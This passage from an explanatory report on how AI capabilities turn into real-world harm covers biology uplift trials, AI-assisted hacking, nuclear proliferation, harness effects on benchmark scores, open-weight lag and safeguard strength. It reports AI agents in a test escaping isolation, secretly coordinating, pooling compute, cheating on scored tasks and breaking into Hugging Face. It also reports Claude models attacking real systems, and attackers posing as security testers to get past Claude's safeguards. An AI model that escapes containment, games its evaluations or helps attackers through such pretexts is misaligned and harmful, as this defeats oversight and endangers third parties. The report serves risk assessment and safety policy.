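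AI generally helps more with desk tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

Anthropic's own tests show the same divide between written planning and laboratory work. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), the company found no evidence that AI improved novices' performance of basic laboratory procedures in 2024. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious errors. The later test used newer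 models, which may explain part of the difference.

AISI says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no numbers and doesn't say how a group without AI did. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in the cell-growing task.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public yet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also compared novices with and without AI, but it was a ten-person pilot. According to one of the Hong trial's authors (METR, 2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author would like such trials to run about twice a year, with quicker tests in between.

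### From laboratory success to an outbreak

The share of novices who could make a dangerous virus could be lower or higher than the 5.2% who finished with AI. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately, all of which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and might have a better model or some training.

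In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to quantify what we can infer about harm from such a trial. Before the results were known, they surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

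Participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once they had seen the results. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% finished with AI and 5% without, it rose to 0.7%. **A fivefold gain in the laboratory therefore only about doubled their estimate of the risk.**

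That direction seems sensible, though these are guesses about a very rare event. The estimate covers accidents as well as attacks, and an accident at an established laboratory doesn't depend on what novices can do. Someone who succeeds in the laboratory must also obtain the materials, avoid getting caught and want to cause an outbreak.

### How much does hands-on knowledge protect us?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into writing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has long argued that it matters more than people assume. Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* covers how a lack of it, together with organisational problems, held back states and terrorists who tried to develop biological weapons. One of the best-known failures is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained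 scientists. None of its several attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s is known to have killed anyone, and it later killed people with nerve gas instead.

This history counts against the view that better advice would be enough, because Aum already had scientists to ask and state programmes had far more. But many state programmes also wanted weapons they could produce in bulk, store and deliver reliably, which is harder than carrying out one crude attack, so we can't infer from their difficulties how hard a crude attack would be.

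Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills, including muscle memory, come from working beside someone who has them. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that written instructions always reflect where they were written. Water, equipment and local expertise differ elsewhere, so anyone following the instructions has to adapt them.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself to carry out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do difficult practical work alone. But it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive doesn't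 require keeping an organism alive.

I think Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, make a more useful argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object to using one term for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

| Skill | Time a beginner needs, as Jia and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | days with supervision, weeks without |
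| Carrying out a whole procedure in order | weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | years |

Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems, as evidence that people can acquire these skills. But most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone novice would lack.

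The Georgetown article's point about local conditions belongs in the fourth row. The two sides could agree on every row of this table and still disagree about whether an attacker can succeed without what the last two rows describe, and no ethical experiment can settle that directly.

The Hong trial has evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices who had no AI learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That supports Jia and colleagues. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Some of the others might have managed it with more time, since eight weeks is near the short end of "weeks to months".

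Hong and colleagues point out that a novice who uses a model in place of a mentor may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas an expert can discard the bad suggestions and use the good ones. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials ended up with the wrong pieces or the wrong method. This objection to models as mentors was strong for mid-2025 models but gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, while the need for practice, equipment and materials doesn't go away in the same way.

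So inexperience probably still protects us from most novices, but less than the history of weapons programmes suggests. Nobody has measured how much protection it gives with current models, and it offers little against trained biologists. METR's author thinks researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, even though experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

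### Hacking has fewer physical steps

For most computer attacks, the tools are software and the target is already online. CSIS notes that models train heavily on code and can work directly with code repositories, command lines and networks. A model that plans an intrusion can often carry out the next step itself, whereas a novice with a good plan for a biological virus still needs a laboratory.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting through stolen data.

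People still chose the targets and built the software that let Claude run the attack with ordinary hacking tools. They got past its safeguards by pretending that the work was legitimate security testing, and they decided at a few important points whether to continue. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results.

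Even when a model does 80 or 90% of the work, how far it takes an attacker towards causing harm depends on what the attacker can already do. The group already had the skill to build the system that the attack needed around the model. A beginner with the same account at Anthropic would have lacked that skill and might have got nowhere. For the group, the main gain was probably speed and scale, because a state's hackers could already break into organisations without AI.

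Some of the help people gave models in 2025 has since become less necessary. GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated attack in 2026 with only an objective, and in the Hugging Face break-in the models chose a real target that nobody had assigned them.

Defenders can also use these capabilities, which can make attacks harder. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. An attacker's model can't use a vulnerability that defenders have already fixed, so testing that model alone can't measure the distance to harm. Finding vulnerabilities first helps only if defenders install the patches in time.

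The path from capability to harm can be long even when the harm is digital. CSIS gives the example of propaganda, which a model can write in any quantity. To influence an election or a social group, the author still needs an audience that pays attention and trusts the source. Better writing doesn't automatically overcome that social obstacle.

### Nuclear weapons need material

Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, because a model can't supply the fissile material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that undetected proliferation has been unlikely since the Cold War because this material is difficult to get and the large facilities that make it are visible.

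They still think AI could matter for states that have scientists and some nuclear industry. A model could help such a state arrange its centrifuges, simulate a reactor or pass specialised knowledge on to less experienced staff. Combined with 3D printing and other new manufacturing methods, it might also let the state make parts it would otherwise have to import, or work in smaller, less conspicuous buildings.

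Allison and Herzog discuss Montgomery's objection that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states probably already have people who know how to use it, and compare this to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison seems too generous to me, because the hobbyists already knew how to fly drones, while being good at using a chatbot doesn't mean knowing how to run an enrichment plant.

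AI's effect on detection could matter as much as its effect on production. Allison and Herzog model this by subtracting the world's ability to detect a secret programme from a state's ability to hide one. Detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20. Concealment then improves smoothly with commercial AI, while detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did when inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The scores are illustrative, and the model isn't meant to predict a date. It also allows that AI could help inspectors more than it helps states hide programmes, for example by searching satellite images for hidden plants.

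Getting fissile material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon only for a country that doesn't have it. Once a state is as close to having it as Iran was in 2022, much of the remaining work is design, calculation and skilled manufacturing, where a model might save time.

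## How much does integration change what a model can do?

Most of the obstacles described so far arise after a model has finished its work. Integration also matters earlier, because the software and tools around a model affect how well it does that work. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7% on a test with one set of connecting software and 99.9% with another.

### What counts as the model's own ability?

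*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by which an AI system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The definition doesn't specify what the system may use while trying. A person may need a pencil to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and a model's abilities similarly depend on its equipment.

A tool is a program or device that the model can use, such as a web browser or a calculator. A scaffold is a program that organises the model's work, for instance by splitting a task into steps and passing results between several copies of the model. A harness is the software that runs the model on a task. It shows the model what has happened, carries out the actions the model chooses, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. (People often use "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably.)

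Affordances are the actions a system's surroundings make possible, and permissions are the actions its operators authorise. A hospital's diagnostic model might have a connection that lets it order blood tests, but permission only to read records.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) distinguishes three senses of "capability" by the affordances each assumes. A system's **absolute capabilities** are everything it could do with whatever affordances it needed. Its **contextual capabilities** are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its **reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain for itself.

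One of their examples is a model, such as GPT-4, that can't add two six-digit numbers unaided but can use a calculator. The table shows that model in four situations.

| Situation | Absolutely capable of the sum? | Reachably capable? | Contextually capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored on a disk, not running | yes | no | no |
| Running, with no tools | yes | no | no |
| Running, with a web browser | yes | yes, if it finds an online calculator | no |
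| Running, with a calculator connected | yes | yes | yes |

The model is the same in every row. The third row is easy to overlook, because a tester who asks for an immediate answer will see the model fail.

Absolute capability is the hardest of the three to measure because no tester can try every possible tool. The concept also stops being useful when the tools are powerful enough, since even a weak model could do almost anything with a much stronger model as a tool. To estimate danger, it makes more sense to ask what is reachable from a particular setting.

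Small changes to that setting can matter. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a model that can't hack, whose operator adds the documentation for hacking software to its standing instructions. The system might then be dangerous even though nobody has retrained the model. They therefore want auditors to review any proposal to expand a system's affordances, whether or not the developer has released the system.

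### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories so they fit in its memory.

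| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
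| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly the same when both use maximum effort, 62.7% against 98.6%. At low effort, it grows to about 80 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better runs also cost less.

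OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol then had only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. As the record grew, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

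OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize, which designed the test, then found the same pattern with Astra.

Comparing scores across harnesses can make progress look faster than it is. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra led by 55 points. The other 37 points came almost entirely from changing Astra's harness. The Next Web admits it made this mistake in its launch coverage.

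ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it wants to compare companies' models under equal conditions. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker will use whatever works best. OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so getting them takes no special skill. If 90% on some test were the threshold for danger, Astra would score 27 points below it with the Standard harness, even though ordinary users already had a version that scored above it.

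The effect won't be this large on every task. These games depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier, and the Standard harness makes that difficult.

### How much can tools add without retraining?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with C operations performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with C′ operations performs without it, then

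compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

In one case, a model with 6.7 billion weights learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from using tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Most of the techniques reviewed had gains equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase.

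| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 | about 0.1% | no change |
| Answering questions with a web browser | more than 13 | about 0.01% | no change |
| Asking the model to think step by step | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
| Having several copies work as an agent | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
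| Generating 100 answers and picking the best | more than 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures suggest that legal thresholds based on training computation could miss some capable models. A developer could train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's limit, and add a technique with a gain of 5. On the relevant benchmark, the result would match a model trained at the limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to regulating individual models partly because a system's risks also come from its scaffolding and the computing power used to run it.

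Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also mostly narrow. A calculator, for example, helps a model only with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with everything. The gains also can't simply be added to today's models, because developers have since built in some of these techniques. OpenAI, for example, now trains its models to reason privately before they answer.

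Even so, the review reveals a gap in developers' safety margins. A margin that allows only for the next model leaves out improvements people may make to the current one after testing. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a "safety buffer" to cover them. Far more people can afford to make these improvements than the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

The estimates leave out human labour. A technique that uses 0.1% as much compute as the original training may still have taken a research team months to develop, so low compute use doesn't show that integration is quick.

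### Scoring a system's surroundings

Testers might make more progress by assessing a model's surroundings directly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, propose this for loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how those capabilities combine, or at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on the deployment context, affordances and permissions, which people can inspect and change today.

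A system's deployment context is where it works and what job it does there. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military setting, but its job is much less risky than choosing targets. A context is "high-stakes" if a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone had time to stop it. The main candidates are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research.

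For each affordance, they would ask whether the task requires it and what else it would let the system do. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their passwords might allocate itself more computing power. For permissions, they recommend granting only those the task needs, and weighing any benefit of granting more against the loss of human oversight.

Stix and colleagues don't assign numbers or say which measures should decide whether a context is high-stakes. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, shows how scoring might work. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and uses cut-offs to decide which risks need more controls. In its example of an AI research assistant, using a compromised model scores 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, because the assistant's task is narrow.

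A similar scale for the three parts of the Apollo proposal could look like this. The end points are illustrative.

| Part | Question for the scorer | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | How bad would a malfunction be, and could people stop it in time? | transcribing archives | selecting military targets |
| Affordances | What could the system do with everything it can reach? | read a fixed set of files | use the internet, run any code and open accounts |
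| Permissions | What may it do without asking a person? | nothing that changes anything | everything it is able to do |

Suppose our hospital's diagnostic model, which could only read records, is connected to the test-ordering system and allowed to order tests without a doctor's approval. The context might stay at 3 while affordances rise from 2 to 3 and permissions from 1 to 4. The model is no more capable, but its mistakes can now affect patients directly.

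Adding the scores would be misleading, because permissions and affordances depend on each other. As Stix and colleagues note, a system with permission to post on a social media site can't do so without access to the site. The reverse case is more worrying, because a system with access but no permission is held back only by its willingness to obey, unless its operators have also built a technical barrier. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems may persuade people to grant them more permissions and affordances, or get round the restrictions on their own.

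### When the surroundings are not what testers think

Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed that testers can be wrong about a system's affordances even in an environment they control.

In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wanted to estimate its models' maximum hacking ability, so it left off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, but the agents got onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also found a way to communicate with one another, though they were supposed to work independently. They shared discoveries and combined the computing power of separate tests. OpenAI says this took them well beyond what any single agent might have achieved.

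A score from this test would seem to describe one agent in a sealed environment, but some of the agents were working together online. A high score could overstate the agents' skill at the tasks, because most of them had already found the correct answer by cheating and OpenAI's scoring didn't check how they got it. The score could also understate the danger, because it didn't count the break-in, which was much stronger evidence of danger than a correct answer.

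Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. The agents looked for a way round their assigned work partly because they had failed at it. Testers might normally find such failures reassuring, since they suggest a limit on what the models can do.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

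In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, using the internet was a contextual capability for Anthropic's models from the start, though the testers didn't know it. For OpenAI's models, it was a reachable capability, because they first had to get past a barrier. Checking the connection before the test would have revealed Anthropic's mistake. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose testers would also have needed to know whether their models could get past the barrier, which is close to what the test was meant to find out.

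Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't the chance that a model with internet access will attack someone. The models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. They also mostly believed that their targets were part of the exercise, so the rate is little help in estimating how often they would attack a target they knew to be real. One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

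OpenAI infers from the Hugging Face break-in that the hacking abilities seen in tests also apply in the real world. A single success shows that they can, but not how often they would work against typical organisations. However, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

### Does integration buy time?

Some people expect integration to remain slow, specialist work that gives everyone else time to prepare, and there is good evidence for this. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage had to build its own software around the model. The researchers who designed bacteria-infecting viruses needed extensive laboratory screening as well as software to filter the designs. According to CSIS, institutional barriers and rules about human judgement also slow the adoption of AI in critical military systems.

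The opposing view is that capable agents increasingly do the integration themselves. In another experiment with ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs that read the board, predicted what would happen and searched for a plan. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and for handling moving patrols. In 2023, a human researcher would probably have written that scaffold. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went further by obtaining affordances that their developer had deliberately withheld and dividing the work among themselves.

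Both examples count against treating integration as work that only people can do, though neither shows an agent connecting itself to an unfamiliar organisation starting from nothing. ARC Prize supplied the place to run code, and its games have fixed rules. OpenAI's agents began with computers, software and a lot of computing power.

Human integration work is also easy to copy. OpenAI had to investigate why Sol was doing so badly at the puzzle games, but anyone who has read the explanation can now change the same two settings. A good scaffold may take months to build, but other groups may then only need to download it.

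The delay from integration depends on how much of the work is software. Suppose a project takes twelve months, nine for software and three for approvals and equipment. If agents make the software work ten times faster, the project takes 3.9 months, and it can't take less than three months however fast they work.

Attackers don't wait for approvals, and if their target is online, nearly all of their integration is software work, so the delay could shrink to almost nothing. An attack that needs a laboratory would keep more of its delay, though some of that could shrink too. Anthropic and a first group of laboratories and manufacturers are trying out a shared standard for connecting AI agents to physical devices. It could save engineers from building a new connection for every machine, but someone would still have to obtain the machines and the materials.

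The same reasoning applies to forecasts. **A forecaster who adds today's integration time to the date when a model will reach a threshold will probably overestimate the time left**, because that model will also be better at integration than today's models. If a project takes twelve months today and the new model can do the software part ten times faster, the forecast will be about eight months too late.

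## How should access to a model enter the measure?

Attackers need a model they can use before they can connect it to anything. The date a dangerous capability first exists anywhere can therefore differ from the date a particular actor can use it. The two dates may be the same for the developer's own staff but years apart for a lone criminal. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, calling the building of a capability "development" and its spread to various users "diffusion".

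A test of the best model can help establish only when the capability first existed. To find out when someone else could use it, we have to know how the developer controls access.

### Five levels of access

| Level of access | Who can use the dangerous capability | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | the developer's staff | almost nothing |
| Selected partners | organisations the developer has vetted | an application and a contract |
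| Public service with safeguards | any customer who gets past the safeguards | the usage fee, time, and the risk of losing the account |
| Downloadable weights | anyone with suitable computers | computing power |
| Stolen weights | the thief, and anyone the thief shares them with | the theft, then computing power |

Claude Mythos Preview shows that a model can have a dangerous capability well before most criminals can use it. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. But Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. A capability measure would have jumped when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, even though most criminals could do no more than before.

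OpenAI instead restricted only part of GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary customers could use the model from September 2026, but only a small group could use its full cyber functions. A single access level for the whole model would therefore have been wrong either for someone writing a spreadsheet or for someone writing an exploit.

More restricted levels of access still carry some risk. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing at the time. Restrictions can also fail quickly. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after Meta made it available to researchers on request, according to Bernardi and colleagues.

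Once a model's weights are public, running it can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also weaker at these attacks, but on the tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it still cost about a forty-fifth as much.

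### Measuring the lag of open-weight models

The time a capability takes to become downloadable is usually estimated from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time between that date and the day in question as the lag.

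"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would be six months.

Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro illustrate the difference. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight K2.6 on 20 April 2026, five months after Google released the closed Gemini 3 Pro. K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index and Gemini scored 153.5, so on central estimates K2.6 had still not caught up. But their likely ranges overlap (148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini), so the generous standard could easily count them as level.

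AISI's figure of four to seven months comes from a different calculation. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks. It then matched open-weight models to closed ones with similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

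Under Epoch's method, the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the average includes days when the leading open-weight model was already getting old. AISI stops counting on the day the open-weight model is released, so its method is better suited to estimating how long defenders had before a capability became downloadable.

### Why the lag may misstate the danger

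The lag measured on benchmarks can be shorter than the lag in dangerous ability. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising public scores. Epoch also can't include models that companies keep to themselves. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the measured lag leaves out those three months.

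The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI says its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities, so we cannot use them to estimate how long open-weight models will take to match closed ones at helping with a biological weapon.

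Past lags may not predict how long the next large advance takes to spread. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

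A four-month lag can also mislead in the other direction, by understating how much an open-weight release changes. During those four months, most people could use the capability only with safeguards, or not at all. For an attacker whom the safeguards had kept out, the open-weight release is the first chance to use it. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of the open-weight models, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without refusing.

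### How capabilities get cheaper

Even if nobody released any weights, more people would gradually be able to train a dangerous model themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a short formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

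Both improvements have two effects. The **access effect** is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The **performance effect** is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) already described the same two effects for training data.

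Together they explain how the lag between leaders and followers can stay the same while a dangerous capability spreads. The leader keeps its advantage by moving on to something better, but the old capability remains just as dangerous. Pilz and colleagues add that followers can catch up if performance reaches a level above which a better model is no more useful.

Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, while better image-recognition algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of reaching that accuracy every six and a half months. The actual cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. The comparison for language models is rougher. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million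 to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a halving every seven months.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears on 1 January 2027 in a model that cost $100 million to train, and the cost of training an equivalent halves every six and a half months. A company with $10 million could train one in about October 2028, and a small group with $100,000 could do so in about May 2032. These dates assume that both have the necessary skill and data, and that frontier models follow the same trend as image classifiers.

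The calculation also assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption later in their paper, because people can also use a hosted service, download a model's weights or steal them. Any of these could bring the date forward by years.

### Safeguard strength as an amount of effort

It is more useful to ask how much effort someone would need to get past a hosted service's safeguards than to ask only whether they work, as is often done, because that effort can be added to the date on which the service opens.

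*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could measure this. Experts on a threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people the developer asks to play the attacker, then tries to get the model to fulfil them. For each member, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled. It adjusts the curves for safeguards it has assessed separately, such as banning accounts, and extends them into a smooth trend.

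The developer uses the result to argue that, with the safeguards in place, the expected amount of large-scale harm from its AI assistant stays below a set threshold. This claim can be true even if the red team eventually succeeds with every request, because the expected harm depends on how many attackers would persist as long as the red team did and what they could then do.

In this invented example, the expected number of catastrophes depends on how much effort misuse takes. Suppose 50 people a year would try to misuse a model for an attack, and one in ten would persist for the 100 hours it takes to get the help they need. If each of those five people then has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that they couldn't have caused otherwise, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.005 a year. Now suppose somebody finds a weakness that cuts the effort to 10 hours, and 60% would persist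 for that long. Thirty people get the help, and the expected number rises to 0.03 a year. A developer with a limit of 0.01 would now be over it, even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

Attackers' behavior is the least certain part of such an estimate. A red team can measure its own hours, but it can't observe how many attackers would give up after ten hours. Some attackers may also be more skilled than anyone on the red team, and one attacker's success could save others most of the effort. The developer therefore has to keep measuring after release.

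### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer begins when there is a clear forecast of the capability, so both better tests and delays to release can lengthen it.

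Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways to use the time, using the example of a criminal who sends AI-written emails to trick a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage if the attack succeeds, for instance by keeping false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen ones.

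How long the buffer lasts depends on the attacker. To continue the example, suppose the developer finishes its $100 million model on 1 January 2027, gives it to selected defenders on 1 March, and opens it to the public with safeguards on 1 May. An attacker working 40 hours a week needs 100 hours to get past the safeguards. An open-weight model matches the developer's model six months after the March release. In August 2025, Epoch reported that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year, so the example allows a year for a model of that size to catch up.

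| Date | Who can now use the capability | Months since it first existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | the developer's staff | 0 |
| 1 March 2027 | selected defenders | 2 |
| mid-May 2027 | an attacker who gets past the safeguards | 4.5 |
| 1 September 2027 | anyone who can rent enough chips to run the open-weight model | 8 |
| 1 March 2028 | anyone with a powerful home computer | 14 |
| late October 2028 | a company with $10 million to train its own model | 22 |

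The lag between releases was six months, but defenders had only two and a half months against the attacker in mid-May. If tests in November 2026 had made the capability foreseeable, defenders would have had about six and a half months against that attacker and ten before the open-weight release.

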